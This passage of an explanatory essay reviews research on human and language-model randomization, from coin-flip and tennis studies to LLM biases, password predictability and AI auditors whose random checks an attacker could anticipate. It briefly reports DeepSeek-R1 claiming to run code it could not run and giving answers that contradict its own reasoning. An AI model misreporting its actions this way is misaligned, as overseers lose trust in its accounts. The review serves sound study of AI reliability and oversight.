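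Others have argued that using memory at all makes people's choices less random. A person who immediately forgot each choice would have nothing to balance, so the next choice would be independent of the last. Wagenaar's own experiments fit this view, since people produced more random sequences when they were distracted or had other things to remember. Having to answer faster should also interfere with memory, but one of the studies that Wagenaar reviewed found that it made people less random, and another found the opposite. More recently, *The role of the working memory storage component* let people see their past choices so that they didn't have to remember them. Their sequences were no more random overall, but the quality took longer to decline as they got tired. This counts against a simple version of Kareev's account, in which a better record of the past should have helped. Memory limits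 also can't easily explain why people prefer sequences that alternate too often when they can see the whole sequence on the page.

Castillo and colleagues propose a third explanation, *local sampling*. The mind starts from the last item and moves a short way, often continuing in the same direction, rather than drawing each item afresh. The researchers asked people to name random heights of British men or women. Successive heights differed by 10 cm on average, compared with 18 cm when the researchers shuffled the same sequences. The original sequences changed direction in 47% of steps, compared with 65% after shuffling.

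Older accounts treat randomizing as an effort to suppress habits such as counting upwards, so Castillo's team tested items that people had no habits for. Volunteers who had just learned a row of syllables still moved between neighbours too often. But when the syllables were laid out in a grid, the lengths of their steps were close to chance, which fits the local sampling theory less well. Most volunteers could also produce heights that followed a bell curve or a flatter spread, depending on which they were asked for. So people can get a complicated target distribution roughly right and still make choices that depend heavily on each other. Local sampling seems to explain digits and heights better than coins, since a coin has only two sides and therefore no near or distant neighbours.

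### Did people understand the task?

Raymond Nickerson objected to much of this research in *The Production and Perception of Randomness* (2002) because the instruction to "produce a random sequence" is ambiguous. It can mean behaving like a coin, so that ten heads in a row is an acceptable answer, or producing a sequence that looks typical of a coin, which makes such a run a poor answer and some balancing of heads and tails sensible. If the instructions don't specify which, the experimenter can't treat balancing as a failure to understand chance.

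*Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* (2023) tested how much the wording of instructions affects people's randomness. It divided 388 people into five groups, and each person made 1,000 choices between heads and tails, with one second for each. Depending on their group, people had to choose randomly, choose freely, be as irregular as possible, imitate an imagined coin, or say which of two coins looked darker, though the coins were identical.

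People who imagined a coin had an average run length of 1.88, close to the 2.00 of a computer's pseudorandom sequences. Those told only to choose randomly averaged 3.04, which means they alternated too little. Run lengths in this group varied enormously between people, so a few who kept pressing the same key may account for much of the high average. The conditions ranked similarly on how uncertain each choice remained given the previous three, a measure on which a fair coin would score 1 bit. The median was 0.94 bits for irregularity, 0.92 for the imagined coin, 0.84 for "choose randomly" and 0.75 for free choice.

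Nickerson's objection is therefore partly right. The word "randomly" on its own is a poor instruction, and the wording of earlier studies may have affected their results. But people still randomized poorly when given better instructions. Poor wording also can't explain the results of Angelike and Musch's digit experiments, in which volunteers received an explanation of randomness beforehand and were still more than twice as predictable as chance.

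### Learning from feedback

Neuringer's *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* (2004) describes a 1986 experiment in which he gave students feedback on how well they randomized, which most volunteers never get. The students typed 1s and 0s over many sessions. Their first 6,000 responses, made without feedback, were easy to tell apart from random ones. Neuringer then showed them their results on one statistical test. Once a student's results matched those of a random source, he added another test, up to a total of ten. By the end, the students passed all ten tests together, and some but not all of the tests they had not practised on.

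Animals can learn something similar. Neuringer and his colleague Suzanne Page fed pigeons for pecking sequences of eight lefts and rights that differed from each of their last 50. There are 256 possible sequences, so a bird pecking at random would earn food about 82% of the time. The pigeons learned to peck almost randomly. When they received food just as often but no longer had to vary, they drifted towards easy sequences such as eight lefts in a row.

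These results show that people can randomize better than they usually do. It is harder to say how much the students learned, because they trained on a fixed list of tests, and a sequence can pass any such list and still be predictable. Their failures on other tests suggest that some patterns remained. The training also took thousands of responses, far more practice than an inspector would normally get.

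An opponent gives harsher feedback because it looks for any pattern in a player's choices. In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Labs built machines that played matching pennies against people. David Hagelbarger's machine looked for patterns in how a player responded to wins and losses, and it won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds. Its human opponents lost an average of roughly 0.07 pennies a round, and luck alone would almost never produce such a lead over so many rounds.

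Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler machine, which he described in *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine* (1953). It sorted the player's situation into one of eight types, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides in between. It recorded whether the player had switched or stayed the last two times each type came up. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random. The machine used only a handful of relays and stored sixteen moves, but this was enough to find patterns in human play.

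### Playing for money

Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu (1992) compared people who played matching pennies against each other with people who had standard instructions to imitate a coin. The players produced sequences closer to random, while the other group switched between heads and tails 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. In a later paper, Budescu and Rapoport attributed the improvement to memory, since watching an opponent makes it harder to keep track of past choices. But players also have a reason to avoid being predictable, because they lose money when they are, and the comparison can't separate these two causes.

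Barry O'Neill (1987) designed a card game to test whether people choose cards in the equilibrium proportions. Two players each pick an Ace, a Two, a Three or a Joker. The first player wins if both pick the Joker, or if they pick two different number cards. Otherwise, the second player wins. In equilibrium, each player picks the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time. If the second player does this, the first player has a 40% chance of winning with any card, because the Joker wins against the Joker and each number card wins against the other two. The first player therefore has no reason to prefer one card over another.

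Twenty-five pairs played 105 rounds each, for a nickel a round. The first players chose the Joker 36% of the time on average, and the second players 43%. Both figures are close to the 40% that theory predicts, and the game became a standard example of people playing roughly as predicted.

The individual records look worse. Someone who followed the equilibrium mix would nearly always play the Joker between 31% and 49% of the time, but actual players ranged from 16% to 72%. The 72% belonged to a second player who chose the Joker in 76 of 105 rounds. The opponent could have won all 76 by always playing the Joker, although the second player might have noticed and changed tactics. The opponent played it only a third of the time and won 44 rounds in total.

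*Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* (Brown and Rosenthal, 1990) reanalyzed O'Neill's data and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on their earlier ones. ("Minimax" play is equilibrium play in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.) Several players also responded to their opponents' past moves, which suggests that they didn't believe their opponents were randomizing either. Play did not get closer to equilibrium as people gained experience. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) tested the same records and found that 15 of the 50 players made choices that depended on their own earlier ones, where chance alone would produce two or three such results. Thirteen of the 15 switched between choices too often, so competition may reduce over-alternation but doesn't eliminate it.

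### When one prize is larger

Real inspections are rarely as symmetrical as matching pennies, and people handle asymmetry badly. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 2001) gives an example. In the basic game, the row player earned 80 cents for matching the column player and 40 for not matching, while the column player earned the reverse. About half of the players in each role chose each action, as theory predicts. Goeree and Holt then raised one of the row player's prizes from 80 cents to 320.

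| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Top | row 320, column 40 | row 40, column 80 |
| Row chooses Bottom | row 40, column 80 | row 80, column 40 |

The row player should still choose Top half the time, because the row player's equilibrium mix depends on the column player's payoffs, which haven't changed. An inspector's equilibrium audit rate depends on the worker's payoffs in the same way. But 96% of row players chose Top. When the researchers lowered the prize to 44, only 8% did.

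The column players largely anticipated this. In the game with the prize of 320, 84% of them chose Right, close to the 87.5% that theory predicts. Because 16% still chose Left, row players earned slightly more by going for the big prize with Top, about 85 cents on average compared with 74 for Bottom. But the row players were open to exploitation. A column player who always chose Right would have earned 78 cents on average, compared with 60 in equilibrium, and a row player choosing Top would then have earned only 40.

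Each person chose only once, so the 96% doesn't show how any one person would mix choices over a long series, only that a large prize leads nearly everyone to make the same choice. An auditor who always checks the most valuable file would make the same mistake and leave the other files unguarded.

### Tennis, football and baseball

Laboratory players have an hour to learn a game and very little at stake, so economists turned to professionals. Walker and Wooders studied tennis serves, because a server must keep the receiver guessing about direction. In their numerical example, which uses realistic odds, servers who aim left win the point 58% of the time when the receiver guesses left and 79% when the receiver guesses right. Servers who aim right win 73% and 49% of the time, respectively. If the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, servers win 65% of points whichever way they aim.

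Researchers can't observe which way a tennis receiver guessed, so they test servers by counting points won. In equilibrium, a server should win equally often when serving to the receiver's left and right, since otherwise the server would gain by serving more often to the better side. Walker and Wooders tested this on 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top male players. They treated each player's serves from each side of the court as a separate case, giving four cases per match. They also checked whether each server's choices were independent, and ran the same tests on O'Neill's card players.

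| | Tennis servers | O'Neill's players |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 40 | 50 |
| Win rates differ between actions | 1 | 10 |
| Choices depend on each other | 5 | 15 |
| Number expected by chance, each test | 2 | 2.5 |

The servers won 64% of points on one side and 65% on the other, and looked far better than the card players, but they also switched too often. At the 1987 Australian Open, Stefan Edberg's 69 first serves from one side of the court formed 40 runs, while independent choices with the same totals would average 31. Pat Cash switched less often than chance in one case a year later, with 28 runs where the average would be 38. But the 40 cases together contain too many runs for chance to explain.

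*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) reported better randomization in football penalty kicks. Kickers and goalkeepers were about equally successful whichever side they chose, and their choices did not depend on earlier ones. One reason may be the time between choices. A tennis server makes dozens of choices in an afternoon and remembers the last one, whereas a penalty taker may wait weeks for the next kick and then face a different goalkeeper.

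These studies may be too small to catch professionals making mistakes. In Walker and Wooders' example, suppose every receiver guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds. The servers would then win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right, a gap they could exploit. Walker and Wooders calculated that their main test would fail to detect this gap 42% of the time.

In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009), Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt analyzed more than three million pitches in Major League Baseball and 125,000 plays in the National Football League. They found that pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched too often between types of play. They estimated that correcting these mistakes could be worth as many as two extra wins a year to a baseball team and more than half a win a season to a football team. These estimates depend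 on valuing each pitch or play, which is hard in sports with so many possible outcomes, as Walker and Wooders had pointed out. The evidence of excess switching is more reliable because it requires only a record of what the players did.

Tennis players fit the theory better when tested the same way. *Nash at Wimbledon* used about half a million serves, enough to detect much smaller errors. Men's win rates still fitted the theory well. Women's fitted less closely, especially on first serves, but far better than those of O'Neill's players. However, serves still depended on earlier serves. Professionals therefore seem able to learn the right frequencies when they play one game for years against opponents who punish mistakes, but even they struggle to make each choice independent of earlier ones.

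Researchers disagree about whether professional players can transfer this skill to other settings. In *Experientia Docet*, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2008) reported that Spanish professional footballers played close to equilibrium in laboratory card games, including O'Neill's, while students did not. In *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, Levitt, John List and David Reiley (2010) ran similar experiments with poker players, bridge players and American soccer players, and found no such advantage.

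John Wooders (2010) then reanalysed the Spanish data in *Does Experience Teach?*. Footballers who had used a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to use it too rarely in the second. Their totals were close to the equilibrium mix because they corrected for past choices (quota filling). By this measure, the students behaved more like independent randomizers than the professionals did. The evidence that expertise carries over to a new game is therefore weak.

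### Dice, lots and tables

People who need a random choice that others will trust usually throw dice, draw lots or look up a table rather than choose in their heads. The police at Los Angeles airport used a computer to randomize their patrols. In 1955 the RAND Corporation published *A Million Random Digits with 100,000 Normal Deviates*, a book of digits from an electronic roulette wheel, for researchers to use. Even the wheel developed a detectable bias, so RAND added the digits in pairs and kept the last digit of each sum.

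Drawing lots can go wrong too. On 1 December 1969, the United States held a lottery to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. Officials put 366 birth dates into capsules, one month after another, and mixed them poorly before drawing. Stephen Fienberg (1971) analysed the outcome in *Randomization and Social Affairs*. With fair mixing, each month's average draft number would have differed from about 183.5 only by chance. January's average was 201 and December's was 122, so men born in December were more likely to be called up early. For the 1970 lottery, officials loaded the capsules into the drums in random orders that the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) had drawn from tables.

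## What happens when a language model is asked to choose at random?

A tester can ask a language model for random numbers in two ways. The tester can start a new conversation for each number, so that the model never sees its earlier answers, or ask for a whole list in one answer, so that the model sees the numbers it has already written when it writes the next. An auditing model might likewise pick one file each time someone starts it, or schedule a month of inspections at once.

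Separate conversations share no memory, so when a model picks one random number in each, only the probabilities can be wrong. When it writes a list of numbers in one conversation, the numbers can also depend on each other. Researchers need many answers in either case, because no single answer can show that the model failed. For example, 7 is a valid random digit, and looks odd only when a model gives it nearly every time. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark for random choice, therefore compares a model's repeated outputs with the target distribution.

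Early studies didn't always separate the two ways of asking. In 2023 Aspen Hopkins, Alex Renda and Michael Carbin found that models chose some numbers too often. In 2024 a team led by Jia Gu (not the Gu at Google DeepMind cited elsewhere) found that models could understand probabilities but struggled to sample according to them. Zhao and colleagues point out that the 2024 team asked for 100 numbers in one answer, so it couldn't tell whether a model can sample a single number correctly without seeing earlier ones.

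### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

Zhao's team, which presented its results at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested both ways of asking on the same models. For each of 15 target distributions, every model wrote 1,000 numbers in one answer and gave another 1,000 in separate requests. The distributions included a coin that gives 1 with probability 70%, an even spread between 0 and 1, a bell curve, and less familiar ones such as the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values.

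The researchers then applied standard statistical tests, set so that a perfect generator would fail about one time in a hundred. A model passed the coin test if about 66% to 74% of its flips were 1s. With only 100 flips, as in the 2024 study, any share from about 58% to 82% would have passed.

| Model | Passed, one long list (of 15) | Passed, separate requests (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 6 | 0 |
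| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot) | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Google) | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-4-Scout (Meta) | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (Mistral) | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 0 | 0 |

When models wrote a list of values, the median model passed for one in 15 distributions. When each value was requested separately, only Llama-4-Scout passed, and only for the coin flip. Newer models weren't clearly better, since GPT-5.2 passed fewer of the list tests than GPT-4o, which is more than a year older.

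Most of the failures in separate requests were large. Zhao and colleagues also measured how far, on average, a model's numbers would have to move to match the target distribution. For a coin with sides 0 and 1, this distance is the gap between the model's share of 1s and the correct share. Five models had a distance of 0.32 and GPT-4o had 0.31, about what a model would get by answering 1 every time. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would have a distance of 0.25. No model got below 0.15, and three were above 0.25.

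The paper reports that models do worse as distributions become more complicated, but the pattern is loose. GPT-4o's lists passed on all three of the simplest distributions, none of the four in the middle group and three of the eight hardest. Longer lists didn't help. In tests of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 with lists of 50 to 2,000 numbers, those longer than about 1,000 drifted further from the target.

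The higher scores for lists need some care, because these tests ignore the order of the numbers.

### Favourite numbers and favourite positions

When a model gets a separate request for each random number, its answers cluster on a few numbers. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 such requests to six models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. The requests covered seven languages, six temperatures and three ranges of numbers. For the range 1 to 5, the usual answer was 3. For 1 to 10, it was 7, which GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 gave about 80% of the time. For 1 to 100, common answers included 37, 47 and 73.

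The models also avoided the ends of each range. In the range 1 to 10, most answers were between 4 and 8, and only DeepSeek-R1 ever gave 1, 2 or 10. Based on these answers, an auditor who numbered ten files and asked one of the other five models to pick one at random would never open the first two files or the last.

Answers also varied with the language of the request. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time when asked in English but only 34% of the time when asked in Japanese.

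Models still have favourites when the instructions clearly ask for equal chances. Coronado-Blázquez asked only for "a random number", which doesn't clearly require equal chances, and Nickerson raised a similar objection to the instructions in experiments on people. Jang and colleagues asked explicitly for a uniform random choice, 200 times for each kind of item. Their main model gave 7 in 97% of answers between 1 and 10, 42 in 78% of answers between 1 and 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When they told it not to pick 42, it switched to a new favourite, giving 37 in 52% of answers.

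Many models favour the same numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) measured the full distribution over possible answers, rather than sampling them, in 33 tests of post-trained models. The most likely answer between 1 and 5 was 3 in 30 of the tests, and the most likely between 1 and 10 was 7 in 28. The models agreed less when the range was 1 to 100. The top answer was most often 42, but it was 73 in six tests, 47 in two and 37 in one. So an attacker who doesn't know which model is choosing among ten files can still make a good guess at the choice, though with a hundred files it would help to know the model.

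Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar habits in Qwen3, OLMo 3, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, using 1,024 separate requests for each distribution. When Qwen3-8B had to pick a number from 1 to 100 without reasoning first, it answered 42 every time.

They also found that the order of the options matters. When asked to choose randomly from left, right, up, down and fire, in that order, the models favoured "up". When the order was up, down, left, right, fire, the models favoured "left" and "right". The favoured options were third in the first list and third and fourth in the second, so the models may tend to choose from the middle of a list. This could matter for an auditor that picks files from an alphabetical list, since whoever names the files can influence where each one appears.

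Reasoning at length doesn't fix this. Coronado-Blázquez read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers. In about 60% of cases the model proposed running a Python function, which it had no means to do, and sometimes it reported a result anyway. In other cases it used imaginary dice, the letters of a word, or an invented birthday. In one answer it made up seven coin flips, converted them from binary and got 74. The number at the end of the reasoning often differed from the number in the answer. Gu's team also saw this mismatch in Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a summary of the reasoning ended on 3 but the answer was 8.

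Some models do choose almost evenly on some tasks. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-k2.5 came close to an even spread when asked in English for whole numbers from −10 to 10, but it collapsed completely in Chinese. Most of the models tested were also nearly uniform when they made up four-digit PINs, and Qwen-3.6 scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The PIN results are encouraging, but there are 10,000 possible PINs, and a test would need far more than 10,000 answers to show that each was equally likely.

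### Asked for 49%, answering 0%

An auditor usually needs unequal probabilities, such as a 10% chance of checking a task. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) told eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. They made 100 separate requests for each probability.

When models were asked to answer "1" with a stated probability, their share of 1s stayed near zero until that probability reached 50%, then jumped to nearly 100%. A reliable randomizer's share would rise steadily with the stated probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of requests when asked for 45%, and the models almost never answered "1" when asked for 49%. This pattern of always choosing the more likely option when given options with stated probabilities is called the *step response*.

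A step response is close to the worst case for an auditor. If asked to check 10% of tasks, a model that behaves this way will check none. Raising the target to 14% as a safety margin makes no difference, and raising it to 51% makes the model check every task.

A small change in the target probability was enough to override the models' preferences for particular words. Yang and Zhang tested 11 pairs of words, with a target of 50% for each word. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" about 98% of the time, for example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred "moon". Gemini also mildly preferred whichever word came first. But when Yang and Zhang lowered the target for the first word to 49%, Gemini never chose it in any pair.

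Not every model behaves this way under every prompt. On the 70% coin used by Zhao and colleagues, a pure step response would miss the target by 30 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed by about 12 points and Kimi-K2 by about 18, while Llama-4-Scout came close enough to pass.

With three options, the results were less consistent. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40% and varied that of "2" between 0% and 60%, leaving the rest for "0". When "1" was the most likely option, all five models in this test chose it nearly every time. But when "0" had a 50% probability, making it the most likely option, its share of the answers ranged from 0% for one model to 100% for another.

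Models can fail to randomize even when they understand the probabilities. In another test, five models had to assign an ambiguous piece of genetic data to gene A or gene B, given that 1,000 clear pieces had matched A and 1,500 had matched B. To keep the totals accurate, a model should choose A 40% of the time. All five worked this out correctly in their reasoning but still chose B almost every time.

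### Why a correct average can hide dependence

Yang and Zhang next asked for several answers per request, and the average response came closer to the stated probabilities. They scored it on a scale where 0 is a perfect match with those probabilities and 1 is a perfect step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50 with two answers per request, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

The answers behind these averages were still far from random. When the model gave two answers and the target was just under 50%, the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". The model seemed to use its second answer to offset its first. The average was near the target, but anyone who knows this pattern can predict both answers.

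An average can look right in several ways, as three methods of producing two answers show.

| Method | Average share of 1s | First answer is "1" | Second answer, guessed after seeing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "0", then "1" | 50% | 0% | right 100% of the time |
| "0, 1" or "1, 0", decided by a fair coin | 50% | 50% | right 100% of the time |
| Two independent fair coins | 50% | 50% | right 50% of the time |

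A tester who looks only at the average can't tell these methods apart. Checking each position separately is enough to detect the method in the top row, but not the one below it, because each of that method's answers is a fair coin flip on its own. To detect that method, the tester has to look at both answers together.

Another way to detect dependence is to count how much the totals vary. If each of n answers is "1" with probability p, the expected number of 1s is np, whether or not the answers depend on each other. The variance of that number, though, is

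np(1 − p) + 2 Σ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

where Xᵢ is 1 if answer i is "1" and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all pairs of answers. For independent draws the covariances are zero. If a model uses later answers to correct earlier ones, they tend to be negative, and the totals vary too little.

Yang and Zhang asked five models for ten answers, each with a 15% chance of being "1", and repeated the request 1,000 times. Ten independent draws would contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time, none about 20% of the time, and three or more about 18% of the time. Most of the models gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of runs. This is quota filling, and a quota of one in ten is also below the requested 15%. Qwen 3 gave no "1" in 98.8% of runs.

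Using only the last answer, on the theory that the model randomizes better after a few tries, doesn't solve the problem. With ten answers, the ninth and tenth were each still much closer to a step than the average of all ten was.

### Lists that repeat themselves

Gu and colleagues examined how a model's answers depend on its earlier ones over longer stretches. In one experiment, they repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a digit from 0 to 9 and listed all its previous answers in each request. This brought the digit frequencies fairly close to equal, but the model tended to avoid its recent answers, and this effect was visible up to about ten answers back.

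The researchers print one of these histories, and the habit is visible without any statistics. Its first ten digits are

4, 8, 2, 6, 3, 5, 9, 1, 0, 7

which contain every digit exactly once. So do the next ten. Ten independent digits manage this about once in 2,800 attempts. The history has 60 digits in all and never repeats a digit immediately, whereas 60 independent digits would contain about six immediate repeats. An opponent who had watched the first nine digits could have named the tenth with certainty, just by seeing which one was missing.

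Results were worse when the model saw only its latest answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then tended to alternate between 7 and either 1 or 2. Qwen3-32B struggled to get even the frequencies right, with or without the full history.

When Gu's team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 digits in one answer, the frequencies again looked roughly even overall, but some lists turned into loops. One began irregularly, then after about 40 digits repeated the block 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0 until it ended. Another ended up counting from 0 to 9 over and over. Such loops pass a frequency test, as alternating heads and tails would. The start of a list was also predictable, because certain values appeared more often among the opening digits from one run to the next. Gemini also failed to track the length of its lists, some of which ran to more than 10,000 digits.

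Zhao and colleagues attribute the better scores of lists to this kind of self-correction, and the loops show that those scores guarantee little. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, an overview published in November 2026, still describes models as unable to produce random numbers reliably. It cites earlier work in which the most common kind of sequence from post-trained models contained no repetitions.

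### Exam questions, coats and passwords

Failures like these also appear when the random choice is a small part of a larger task. Zhao and colleagues had six of their models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, one per request, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put only 4.5% of the correct answers at A and 54.6% at C, so a student who knew no medicine could score 54.6% by always answering C. GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D.

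All six models were far from an even split. Each request produced a single question, so a model couldn't balance its answers against earlier ones and could only have followed the instruction by randomizing. Gu and colleagues also found that Gemini models favoured C when writing questions about probability theory, though the prompt didn't specify where to put the correct answer.

The same six models wrote image-generator prompts describing people in coats. Seven coat colours were supposed to appear equally often, but Llama-3.3-70B made 96% of the coats green. The people's heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the models produced standard deviations of 0.9 to 5.6 cm. Llama-4-Scout, the only model that had passed the coin test, made 97.2% of the people women when the target was 50.5%. Passing the coin test evidently doesn't mean that a model will get the odds right in other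 tasks.

Passwords are a more worrying case because they are meant to be hard to guess. For its study *Vibe Password Generation*, the AI security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to generate a password in 50 fresh conversations each. In February 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted the results for Claude in *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*.

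Claude's 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character password came up 18 times. None of the passwords repeated a character, although a random 16-character password drawn from the same set of 70 characters would avoid repeats only about 16% of the time. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the letter v.

Common password checkers rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits of entropy because it looked like a jumble of letters, digits and symbols. Irregular estimated the real figure at about 27 bits, based on how often each character appeared in each position. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the probabilities the model assigned to each character and estimated about 20 bits for a password that should have had more than 120.

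Even 27 bits overstates the strength of Claude's passwords if an attacker knows which model made them. The most common password made up 36% of the answers, which corresponds to a min-entropy of 1.5 bits. With 50 answers, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half, but even at the low end an attacker would get in on the first try about one time in four.

People already use passwords generated by language models. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for fragments typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of matches, including in test code and setup instructions.

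## Are language models more predictable than people?

People also favour 7 when picking random numbers and alternate too often between heads and tails, so the failures of language models don't by themselves show that a human auditor would randomize better. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) told six models to flip 20 coins, a task psychologists have long given to people, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. They compared the answers with a fair coin and with published results for people.

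The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All date from 2023 or 2024, so they are several generations old.

| | Fair coin | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flip is heads | 50% | about 80% | over 94% |
| Switches in eight flips | 3.5 | 3.7 to 4.2 | around 5 for most |
| Error in predicting the eighth flip | 0.25 | 0.243 | lower for most |

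### Heads first, then tails

People start with heads partly because the phrase "heads or tails" puts it first. When the instructions mention heads first, 87% of people begin with heads, compared with 67% when tails comes first. The models also reacted to the wording, but differently. At the highest temperature, Qwen began with heads 47% of the time when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% of the time when it mentioned tails first.

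After the first flip, most models switched between heads and tails too often. At temperature zero, GPT-4 often just alternated the two. Higher temperatures made the sequences less regular, but most models still switched about five times in eight flips on average, or about 70% of the time. They also produced long runs even less often than people do, and three heads in a row almost never appeared.

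### What the prediction error means

The last row of the table measures how well the earlier flips predict the next one. A forecaster sees seven flips and states a probability p that the eighth will be heads. The error is the average of (p − x)² over many sequences, where x is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of exactly 0.25. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) notes that no rule can beat that on average if the flips come from a fair coin.

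If the true probability of heads after some particular run of flips is q, and the forecaster knows it, the expected error is

q(1 − q)

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives the more likely side of the next flip a probability of q, the expected squared error is q(1 − q). This is 0.24 when q is 60%, 0.16 when q is 80% and zero when the next flip is certain. A forecaster with an error only slightly below 0.25 can therefore still do usefully better than chance. With an error of 0.243, a well-calibrated forecaster could call up to 58% of flips correctly.

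The 0.243 comes from *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017), which is based on 21,975 strings of eight flips written by 471 online workers. The workers switched between heads and tails only 52.7% of the time, and knowing that rate alone would lower the error to just 0.249. They were predictable mostly because of longer patterns. For example, after tails, heads, tails, they wrote heads 60% of the time.

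For Llama 3, Van Koevering and Kleinberg report an error of 0.149, which corresponds to predicting up to 82% of flips correctly. GPT-4 could be even more predictable. Given a record of one flip, it assigned a 0.1% probability to heads if that flip was heads and 99.6% if it was tails, so an opponent who saw the flip could have predicted the next one almost every time.

The comparison somewhat favors the people. Kleinberg and colleagues told their workers they would be paid only if a computer couldn't confidently identify their flips as human, while the models got a bare instruction. The researchers also excluded 167 people, about a quarter of the total, for writing the same string more than five times, a rule that would also have excluded a model at temperature zero.

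The most important difference is that the human figure pools everyone's flips. If one person nearly always switches and another nearly always repeats, each is easy to predict, but their combined flips could look like those of a fair coin. The researchers fitted a separate forecast to each model. Fitting one to each person would be a fairer comparison, and people would then look more predictable than 0.243 suggests.

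### Models that came close

Two models did about as well as people or better. GPT-3.5 at high temperatures had errors similar to people's, and it sometimes produced long runs, which the other models rarely did. But at a temperature of 1.5, about 81% of its responses were unusable because it declined the task or wrote something other than a list of flips, so the result at that temperature covers only the remaining fifth.

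Llama 3.1 came closer to a fair coin than people did, with an error of 0.248. I still would not rely on it for a coin flip, because it answered "heads" every time the researchers asked for a single flip, at every temperature they report.

 

A smaller version of Llama 3.1 also produced worse sequences under a different prompt. When the researchers asked it for letters separated by spaces, it switched letters 65% of the time. A forecaster who knew only that rate would have an error of about 0.228.

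### Did the models memorize their sequences?

A model that recites coin flips from its training data should be able to finish a sequence it started. Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave five models the first 4 or 10 flips of their own earlier sequences and asked for the rest. The new flips matched the old ones about half the time, as expected by chance, and no continuation matched the original exactly.

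They also looked for coin flips in large collections of web text like those developers use for training, and found that real examples were extremely rare. Where the letters H and T appeared in a row, mostly in computer code, an H usually followed another H, the opposite of the models' pattern. Llama 3 was a partial exception to the finding on memorization, because 97% of its sequences began with HTHH. The researchers couldn't find a source for that opening, which wasn't especially common in the text they searched.

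Another possible cause is tokenization, the way a model's software divides text into tokens. Some models can write "HT" as a single token, so one choice would include a switch from heads to tails. When the researchers blocked all such tokens in Llama 3.1, it switched about as often as before. But the model hadn't been producing any of those tokens under the prompt they used, so the result is weaker evidence against tokenization than it seems.

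Changing the output format gives better evidence of whether tokenization causes the bias. The tested models switched too often whether they separated the letters with spaces or commas or wrote out whole words. Without separators, the smaller version of Llama 3 switched 38% of the time instead of 65%, so it repeated itself too often. Tokenization clearly affects the bias, but it can't be the only cause.

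The models also switch too often when the prompt doesn't mention coins. The researchers tried eight descriptions of a random choice between two options, and found the same pattern with all of them. The switching rate was highest when the models had to assign patients to a treatment or a control group, reaching 80% for Llama 3.1. A doctor who knew where the last patient went could correctly guess the next assignment four times in five, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

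### Digits

With ten options, it is less clear whether people or models are more predictable. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of digits from GPT-3.5 and compared them with those from an earlier study of 37 people.

| Next digit is | Chance | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
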